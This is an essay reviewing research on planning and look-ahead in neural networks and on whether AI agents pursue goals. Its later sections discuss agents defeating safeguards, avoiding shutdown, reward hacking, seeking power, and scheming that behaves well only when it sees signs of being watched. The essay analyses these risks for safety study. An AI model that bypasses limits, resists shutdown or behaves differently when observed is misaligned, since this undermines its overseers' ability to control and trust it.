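The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with a separate search procedure. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone. It suggests a move after processing the position once. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White gives up a knight, Black takes it, and White's rook checkmates.

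The network has separate activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could replace those for one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered position. Doing this to the square where White's second move would land reduced the network's probability of choosing the correct first move, on average by the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 13 per cent. Among the other squares, leaving out the altered square and the one where the first move landed, the most sensitive had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent. A probe could also identify White's second move with 92 per cent accuracy.

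Search compares several lines of play, so looking ahead along only one doesn't count as search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, gives evidence that the same network takes several lines into account and can process information up to seven moves ahead, although its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

Even when the network looks ahead, this may not decide its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have played if it had stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer preferred the winning move but the final output did not. Look-ahead worked much the same in these puzzles as in the ones the network solved. But 87.3 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move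 instead.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. When they changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it found the winning move in 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. So a network can look ahead correctly and still act on a general lesson from its training. A wrong move is poor evidence that the network did not look ahead, and finding look-ahead in a network does not prove that look-ahead produced a particular move.

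### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Some language models seem to choose a rhyme before they start the line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". When researchers suppressed the activations associated with "rabbit", it ended the second line with "habit" instead.

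A plan should also affect the words leading up to the rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) counts a model as planning only if it both represents the final word early and then picks earlier words that lead up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested the second requirement by steering models towards a different rhyme. The earlier words changed more than they did through ordinary random variation in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

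*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between places in a model where a probe can read the coming rhyme and places where replacing the activations makes the line end in a different rhyme. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looked for a place of the second kind at the end of the first line in several small open models. Interventions there did not change the rhyme, and the paper concludes that these models choose the rhyme only when they reach it. Larger models may differ, and a plan could exist in a form that the paper's tools missed.

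Choosing the last word first means having a goal and fitting steps to it, but it doesn't require search. A model could choose "rabbit" because the first line mentions a carrot, without comparing how different lines would turn out.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

Sandmann and colleagues contrast the evidence for look-ahead with work by Nikankin and others, who found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics rather than a general procedure. For 47 + 38, for example, one rule might put the answer in the eighties and another might make it end in 5. Together they give 85, although the network never carries a digit from one column to the next. Other networks have learned a general procedure for modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock.

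An agent might get round blocks in the same way, using separate rules for approaching a goal, avoiding a wall and fetching a key. A probe could still predict its route, because the rules together determine it. Such a collection of rules would be consistent with both GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour and the failure of single-layer interventions, since no single part would decide the move. But a plan spread over many layers could produce the same results.

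### Is there a goal inside to find?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that neither behaviour nor internal evidence can provide an objective measure of whether an agent pursues a goal. We can't tell from watching a mouse run to some cheese whether it wants that piece, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. We can always describe the goal in finer detail, and each description may fit everything the mouse has done.

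Two agents could pursue the same goal through quite different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. A goal may also depend partly on the world outside the agent, so a mouse that represents only "something yellow" can still be searching for cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research in which mice represented their progress through a task without needing to represent the goal explicitly.

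To support the argument, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train a probe to tell which task each network had learned. The probe did no better than chance, but its input was the networks' raw weights, the numbers fixed by training, rather than their activations during the task. The result is therefore weak evidence about probes like those used on the Sokoban network, which read activations on a known board.

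The other objections have more force, but they apply less to whether an agent searches than to what its ultimate goal is. Bush and colleagues could show that a plan guided the next move without deciding whether the network's goal was to put boxes on targets or only to get the reward for doing so. If mechanisms differ between agents, researchers have to repeat the work on each one, but a finding about one agent still stands. Experimenters can also rule out particular descriptions of a goal, for example by moving the food in the five rooms. A similar test for GPT-OSS-20B would mark the goal with a different letter, since the probe for the goal may have been detecting only the letter G.

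Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They prefer to watch agents in realistic simulations without first attributing goals to them. Such simulations could reveal dangerous behaviour, but they would not distinguish between two agents that behave alike for different reasons.

### How much of a model can researchers explain?

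The two-process problem is becoming more pressing as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

According to the same December 2026 update, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how networks work, which has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Tools that translate activations into text have been more successful, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

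In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued for a more hopeful working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*: researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, and had misread early evidence that networks were hopelessly tangled. Even if researchers knew what each neuron responds to, they would still have to trace how thousands of them produced one decision.

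Researchers can find out whether a model searched without fully explaining how it works. Bush and colleagues found and changed the Sokoban network's plans without explaining every connection. But they knew what to look for, because any plan in that game consists of moves and pushes on a small board. An agent repairing a large program doesn't have a short list of possible steps, so researchers would first have to work out what form its plan might take.

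## How flexible must an agent be for arguments about outcome-seeking AI to apply?

Many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous assume that an AI will pursue some outcome and treat people who try to stop it as another obstacle. If recombining learned routines is enough for this behavior, the arguments may cover some fairly simple agents, but if it requires search, they do not cover agents that only recombine routines. The difference matters because researchers can rarely look inside a large AI agent and establish whether it searched.

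### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, linked the ability to get around obstacles to wanting things. Critics had pointed out that language models did not seem to want much, and asked when people who had predicted goal-seeking AI would change their minds. Soares answered that the same models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that both observations were aspects of the same fact. Unexpected problems keep arising during a long task, so an AI that completes it has to notice each one, deal with it and return to the same target rather than pursue something else.

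Soares calls this behaviour wanting "in the behaviourist sense". An AI wants an outcome in this sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He makes no claim about what goes on inside the AI. We would not normally say a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. This kind of wanting comes in degrees, and Soares thinks a chess program has some of it because it steers the game towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays.

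By this definition, the cached-value agent in the five rooms wants to be in G, at least a little, because it reaches G whenever the open doors leave a route, even though it doesn't search. So recombining learned routines can be enough for wanting in Soares's sense. The remaining question is how wide a range of obstacles the agent can handle.

He adds two claims that matter more for safety. The first is that an AI may come to want something other than what its training rewarded. For example, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people wanted food, warmth and company instead, which is why they later invented birth control. The second is that an AI good at removing obstacles will also treat an attempt to shut it down as an obstacle.

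### A plan too large to write down

An AI might avoid all this by writing a complete plan in advance for people to check and carry out, but Soares argued in a comment that for many tasks the plan would be too large. For example, a biologist's next experiment depends on the result of the last one. If each experiment has four possible results, a plan for ten in a row has to cover 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences of results. The planner would also have to work out what it would learn from each possible result, although only one sequence will happen. Sending someone who can think about the results as they come in takes much less work, and Soares sees such a reasoner as a compressed form of the plan.

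Like Ginsberg's count, this is a good reason to doubt that a fixed list would work in a surprising world. It is weaker evidence for search, because a learned rule can also compress a plan.

In *dxu's shortform*, the commenter dxu suggested that as tasks get longer, the possible ways of doing them become so many and so varied that it is hard to pick out the good ones with a simple rule about the steps, while a description of the desired outcome stays short. Reasoning from outcomes back to actions should therefore appear where simple rules about steps no longer work.

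It is unclear how long a task must be before that happens. *social agency* argues that much of what looks like human foresight is learned association. For example, it attributes ordering a cake well ahead of time to a habit, picked up from other people, of ordering food in advance when thinking about food. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes had instead described this as the brain planning with its model of the world. On the essay's view, a society can store long plans as customs, and its members can follow them without working out why they succeed. An AI trained on human writing could pick up thousands of such customs. They would help least with the novel projects that Soares had in mind, since nobody has had time to form customs for those.

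### Does it want what we prompt it to want?

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought Soares's argument switched between two meanings of "want". An AI that is good at saying which action would produce the most X may be just as good when asked about Y, in which case it is skilled at working out consequences without being attached to X. When its prompt names a target, it works around obstacles to that target and so meets Soares's definition, but people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Christiano pointed out that arguments about AI risk rely heavily on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants.

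Another participant replied that controllable wanting is still wanting. They said an AI that wanted only what its prompt told it to want would be very safe, but Soares had claimed that the ability to do long tasks is linked to wanting, not that the wanting must be hidden or uncontrollable. They thought we should first agree on that link, and then ask whether people will be able to see and control the wants of AIs that handle long tasks better than humans do.

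The reply saves Soares's main thesis, but the thesis then gives less reason to expect danger. An AI that wants what its prompt names will stop when the prompt tells it to stop, unless it also wants something else. To argue that such an AI is dangerous, Soares also needs his claim that the AI's real target will differ from the intended one, which he says he supports with even less argument than the first. Byrnes similarly objected in a review of Soares's post that an AI could, like people, want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and that the desire for integrity could win when the two conflict.

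Some participants suggested giving the AI short-term aims even when the task is long. An AI could work on a six-month project while a person rated each hour of its work by how useful it seemed for the whole project. The AI might then learn to do things that look useful to the rater, without aiming for any particular state of the project in six months. Participants disagreed about whether such an AI could compete with one trained on final results. The proposal is also complicated by the question of what counts as the agent, because a program that repeatedly prompts a model for the next useful step may, as a whole, pursue a distant outcome even though the model only answers questions.

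### A score for goal-directedness

If wanting comes in degrees, we should be able to measure it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, which follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may credit something with a goal when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The score is how much better we predict an agent's behaviour by assuming it is pursuing a particular goal than by assuming it chooses at random, whatever mechanism produces that behaviour.

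To calculate the score, the researchers imagine a range of agents that pursue the goal with different levels of success. Each imaginary agent is as random as possible for its level of success, which is what "maximum entropy" refers to. The researchers then find the imaginary agent whose choices best match the real agent's.

Their example is a mouse that finds cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-matching imaginary mouse also gets it right 80 per cent of the time. The score is the average logarithm of the probability which that model gives to the real mouse's choices, minus the same figure for random guessing:

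```
Right 80% of the time: (0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19
Always right:          ln 1 − ln 0.5                          =  0    + 0.69 = 0.69
```

We can score the agents in the five rooms in the same way. Suppose all the doors are open, and we look only at the first door an agent takes out of S. The door to A is right when the food is in G, and the door to B is right when the food is in C. Each agent sees where the food is before it sets out, and the cached values stay fixed. The scores depend on how often we put the food in C:

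| Share of days with food in C | Searcher | Cached-value agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 per cent | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 10 per cent | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 50 per cent | 0.69 | 0 |

A good recombiner therefore gets a perfect score until someone moves the food. Locking doors would not distinguish the two agents as long as a route to the food stayed open. We could also give the cached-value agent a perfect score in every row by testing it for the goal of reaching G, whether or not food is there. The score depends heavily on which goal is tested, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. It also depends on which situations the testers sample, because it covers only behaviour in those situations.

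The score also depends on how hard the goal is. In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as the goal and scored agents that always acted optimally. The score fell as the area grew, since more kinds of behaviour would have succeeded anyway. We learn little about an agent's goal from seeing it get past an obstacle that random wandering would usually get past too.

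An assistant that follows instructions pursues different outcomes as its instructions change, so it will seem to have no goal unless the testers treat the instruction as part of the goal. A good assistant scores very well on "do what the instruction says" but may score badly on any single outcome across all its instructions. The instruction-following score measures the wanting that Soares described. A high score on a single outcome across all instructions would be evidence of the lasting want that Christiano thought the risk arguments required.

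### Clean and messy goals

Even an agent with a lasting goal need not keep that goal in one place and reason from it. Carlsmith's *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, part of a report on scheming AI, distinguishes two ways an AI could be built. In *clean* goal-directedness, the goal sits in something like a slot, and a separate engine of knowledge and reasoning works out how to achieve it. Changing the goal leaves the engine as it was. In *messy* goal-directedness, the AI pursues a goal through a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, each active in particular circumstances. It is then hard to say which parts are goals and which are beliefs or skills.

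Carlsmith connects this with a spectrum from brittle to adaptable systems. At the brittle end are systems he calls "sphex-ish", after a wasp known for repeating a fixed routine. Their behaviour seems to serve a goal, but stops doing so when circumstances change slightly. Systems at the other end adjust to new circumstances and still promote the goal. He puts humans somewhere in the middle. We can often do a decent job of an unfamiliar task by reasoning about how to do it, but we also grab a cookie because we are passing the jar, and follow rules such as "honesty is the best policy" without working out each time whether honesty will benefit us.

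Carlsmith does not expect more capable AIs to lose all their brittleness. A bond trader who has absorbed good rules of thumb will often beat one who reasons through every trade, although the same rules would fail in cryptocurrency markets. An AI that has limited time to think and works in a limited range of situations may also benefit from such rules.

He also argues that messy agents can still be dangerous, since people are messy and some of them seek power. That argument is sound, but people can also reason flexibly about unfamiliar tasks, so we cannot tell from their example how much of that ability an agent could lose and still be a threat.

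### Flexible means and stable ends

*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay sceptical of common stories about AI seizing control, distinguishes two easily confused properties. *Behavioural flexibility* is skill at getting round obstacles to a goal. *Internal coherence* means that an agent's parts all push towards the same goal in a given setting. The essay illustrates coherence with a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever. If we put the rat six steps away and it walks all six, we predict its behaviour better by assuming it is heading for the lever than by assuming it repeats three steps.

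Flexibility and a stable end can each occur without the other. A cactus's spines serve its survival, but it keeps growing them in a greenhouse where nothing will eat it. An agent whose aims kept changing could still be excellent at getting round obstacles. According to the essay, trained AIs are likely to be flexible and to be coherent within each task, but unlikely to want the same outcomes from one task to the next.

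| | Routine means | Flexible means |
|---|---|---|
| The end changes with the prompt | A phone menu that runs a fixed script for each request | An assistant that gets round obstacles to whatever task it has |
| The end stays the same across prompts | The cactus | The AI that Soares warns about |

More flexible planning moves an agent from left to right in this table, but doesn't by itself move it from the top row to the bottom. Researchers can use tests with blocked routes and broken tools to judge which column an agent belongs in. To judge its row, they would have to give the same agent many unrelated tasks and look for an outcome that it favours in all of them.

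Four claims are common in arguments about dangerous AI: that an AI will get around safeguards, find means nobody foresaw, seek resources or power, and scheme. They differ in how flexible and how stable the AI must be for them to hold.

### Getting round safeguards

Recombining learned routines is enough to defeat safeguards that resemble everyday faults. If someone locks the door between S and A to keep the cached-value agent away from G, the agent defeats this safeguard without having any concept of a safeguard. Software agents could do the same with ordinary routines. An agent that has learned to restart programs when they stop may also restart one that somebody stopped on purpose, and one that has learned to try another account when the first lacks permission may bypass a limit that somebody set deliberately.

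An agent that plans by search may still fail to get around a safeguard. One commenter on Soares's post observed that a chess program makes excellent long-term plans but does nothing if its opponent flips the board over or refuses to move its pieces. The program's model covers moves within the game, but not the table, the physical board or the opponent's hands. Search can only find ways around an obstacle that the agent's model includes, so an agent that is only modestly good at recombining learned routines but has broad experience of computers may threaten a safeguard more than an excellent planner that knows only chess.

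Past experience can teach an agent to avoid shutdown without predicting it, even though the agent has to act before it is switched off. Suppose a delivery robot's operators often switch it off in one corridor, so that it earns no reward on those trips. The cached value of that corridor falls, and the robot starts to take another. It now avoids being switched off without having any concept of a switch. If the operators moved to a different corridor, the robot would not avoid that one until it had learned again from experience. An agent does need prediction to avoid a kind of shutdown it has never experienced, for example if it has only read in a document that its operators plan to replace it on Friday.

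None of this requires a lasting goal. An assistant could disable a safeguard in pursuit of a goal during a short task and no longer have that goal a few hours later. The safeguard would stay off even after a new prompt changed what the assistant did next.

### Finding means that nobody foresaw

An agent can surprise its overseers without working anything out, because its routines can be combined in too many ways to check. With 20 routines, it could carry out 20⁵ = 3,200,000 different sequences of five. Overseers who approved every routine may never have considered the sequence that causes harm.

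In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes two simple systems that earned reward by unintended means. One was supposed to stack a red toy brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on height, and it learned to stand the red brick on its end. The other was rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Trial and error during training can produce such tricks, so each system may have learned its trick without predicting what it would achieve.

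Recombination is less useful when the alternative route requires a step that has never been worth taking. In the third five-room test, both doors into A from the agent's side are locked. If we add a door between C and G and the agent has seen it, the searcher goes S→B→C→G on its first attempt, but the cached-value agent still shuttles between S and B. Even if it revised its values, it would try C only after repeated failures that anyone watching could see.

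If an agent reaches a harmful method through repeated failures, overseers have a chance to notice and block it, but an agent that can find the method by search may give no warning. Scenarios in which an AI overcomes human resistance usually involve many new steps that must work the first time, so the AI would need to search for a plan, or at least have someone else's successful plan already stored in its repertoire.

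An agent could also find such a method without using it. Thorstad discusses a scenario by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run medical trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with that aim and to say whether it would do this. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that a language model can recognise what is left unstated in an instruction, but it is weak evidence about an agent in the middle of a long task, which may reach a harmful step through a series of small ones that nobody asks it about.

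### Seeking resources and power

Money, information and freedom to act help with almost any goal, so many researchers expect AIs with very different goals to seek them. They call this *instrumental convergence*. The usual argument is about an agent that works out what would help it reach its goal, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that a weaker condition can produce the same tendency.

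Turner and Tadepalli's first example is the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 to him in some order. Death is worth the most in two of the six possible orders, and in the other four he does best by staying alive. For each order that makes him choose death, swapping death's value with the cherry's or the apple's gives two orders that make him choose survival. Turner and Tadepalli call a way of choosing *retargetable* if changing its settings, such as these values, can redirect it like this from the smaller set of endings to the larger one.

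A chooser does not have to compare values to be retargetable. One of the paper's choosers has a setting from 1 to 6 and goes to the ghost only if the setting is 1, so it survives on five of the six settings. Another picks among the three endings at random and survives two thirds of the time. The "stubborn" chooser goes to the ghost whatever its settings, so it is not retargetable.

An agent that relies on cached values can also tend to keep its options open. Suppose we add a cupboard to the five rooms, next to S, with a door that locks behind whoever enters. We then train five copies of the agent, each with the food in a different place: A, B, C, G or the cupboard. After training, the four copies whose food is outside the cupboard stay out of it. All four keep their options open without searching, though each has a different goal.

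We can't conclude that any of the four wants to have options, since they would still keep out of the cupboard if we moved the food into it. Turner and Tadepalli's result describes what most settings of a training process or a way of choosing will produce, and it covers even the random chooser, which pursues nothing. The claim that worries people is about a single agent that acquires a new resource because it would be useful.

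Recombination covers part of that claim. If money has come before reward in many different tasks, having money will acquire a high cached value, and the agent will collect it in new tasks too. Such an agent may collect more of a familiar resource than its task requires. Thorstad cites an agent that learned to collect keys while learning to open chests, then kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. A planner would have collected only as many keys as it had chests to open. However, an agent without foresight will pass over a resource whose use it would have to work out.

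An agent doesn't need a lasting goal here either. Suppose an assistant obtains a password for each task and never gives one up. After a hundred unrelated tasks, it holds a hundred passwords and has a good deal of power, though it never wanted power for longer than a single task.

Recent replies mostly question how far the pursuit of power would go. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that the standard scenarios imagine an AI with one overriding goal. Evolved agents trade off many values against each other, and the paper argues that a truly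 intelligent AI would have to be as flexible and opportunistic as they are.

These objections concern what else the agent wants, so greater skill at getting around obstacles would not answer them. They are not decisive, though, because people with many values have sometimes pursued power and done terrible harm to others, and an agent made of separate heuristics may have none that applies when restraint is needed.

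Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a mathematical model to defend a limited version of the claim. He assumes an agent that always chooses what it expects to be best by its own standards, so his results do not directly cover an agent that recombines learned routines. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful whatever one wants, but notes that we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, if one key opens a kitchen and a cellar and another opens a library and an attic, which key is more useful depends on what the holder is looking for. A master key, however, is at least as useful as either to anyone. Similarly, Tarsney expects the argument to predict more about agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

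That limits what recombination can explain. No AI will have practised taking nearly absolute power, and an AI would have to take the steps towards it long before any reward arrived to reinforce them. The argument from instrumental convergence depends most on search in this extreme case, which is also where it predicts most.

### Scheming

Carlsmith uses "scheming" to mean behaving well in training as a way to gain power later. He tentatively suggests that this may require a cleaner and less brittle kind of goal-directedness than the other cases. A model that answers short requests helpfully can rely on learned tastes and rules of thumb for much of its work, but a schemer has to calculate that behaving well will help it gain power later, and be ready to stop when it no longer will.

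Carlsmith illustrates the gap with AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. It adapts to many situations in ways that help it win, but is brittle in others. To be a schemer, it would have to play well because it had worked out that doing so would bring it power after training. That takes much more than adapting to an opponent, and Carlsmith thinks it may also take more than advanced work such as science requires.

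Recombining learned routines can still produce behavior that looks like scheming. Suppose trainers punish a model for breaking a rule only when a log file shows that they are watching. The model may learn to follow the rule when it sees the log file and break it otherwise. A schemer would behave the same way, but this model has only learned to respond to a cue.

A form of outcome devaluation could distinguish a schemer from a model that follows the rule out of habit when it sees the log file. Researchers could leave the log file in view but convince the model that good behaviour no longer protects it or brings it influence, because its training is over and nobody will act on the results. A schemer would then have lost its reason to follow the rule, while the habitual model would still follow it. The test is hard to carry out, because a schemer might suspect a trick, and a model that has read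 about schemers might act like one when told that its training is over. The two would also need different remedies. Training the habitual model both with and without the log file might correct its behaviour, but the same training could teach a schemer to look for better signs that it was safe to misbehave.

The ability to search over plans is not enough for scheming either. An assistant could compare thousands of plans for getting a user to a meeting next Thursday and have no aim that lasts beyond the task. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* argues that the usual takeover stories require preferences that extend beyond the training episode and stay the same across contexts. The assistant's aim extends to Thursday but comes from the prompt, whereas a schemer needs an aim of its own that gives it a reason to behave well in every episode.

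Some researchers expect training to produce long-term goals because many such goals would give a model a reason to behave well in training, while only a few goals are the ones its designers intended. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* replies with a parody by Quintin Pope. There are also many ways for an image generator to draw a llama in its early layers and erase it before finishing the picture, but nobody expects one to do so. The number of possible goals is informative only if we already have reason to think that the model will form a lasting goal at all.

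A schemer would not have to calculate all the time. A spy in a government office can decide once what the day job is for, do it mostly from habit, and reconsider only when something important changes. Scheming is therefore compatible with a good deal of messiness, though the messiness may put a schemer at a disadvantage in training. Carlsmith imagines two applicants for a job on a factory farm who are equally able in general. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will get in the way however hard he tries. If an AI's values and skills are mixed together like Bob's, a schemer might do its training tasks slightly worse than a model that cared about them, and training would then tend to favour the model that cared.
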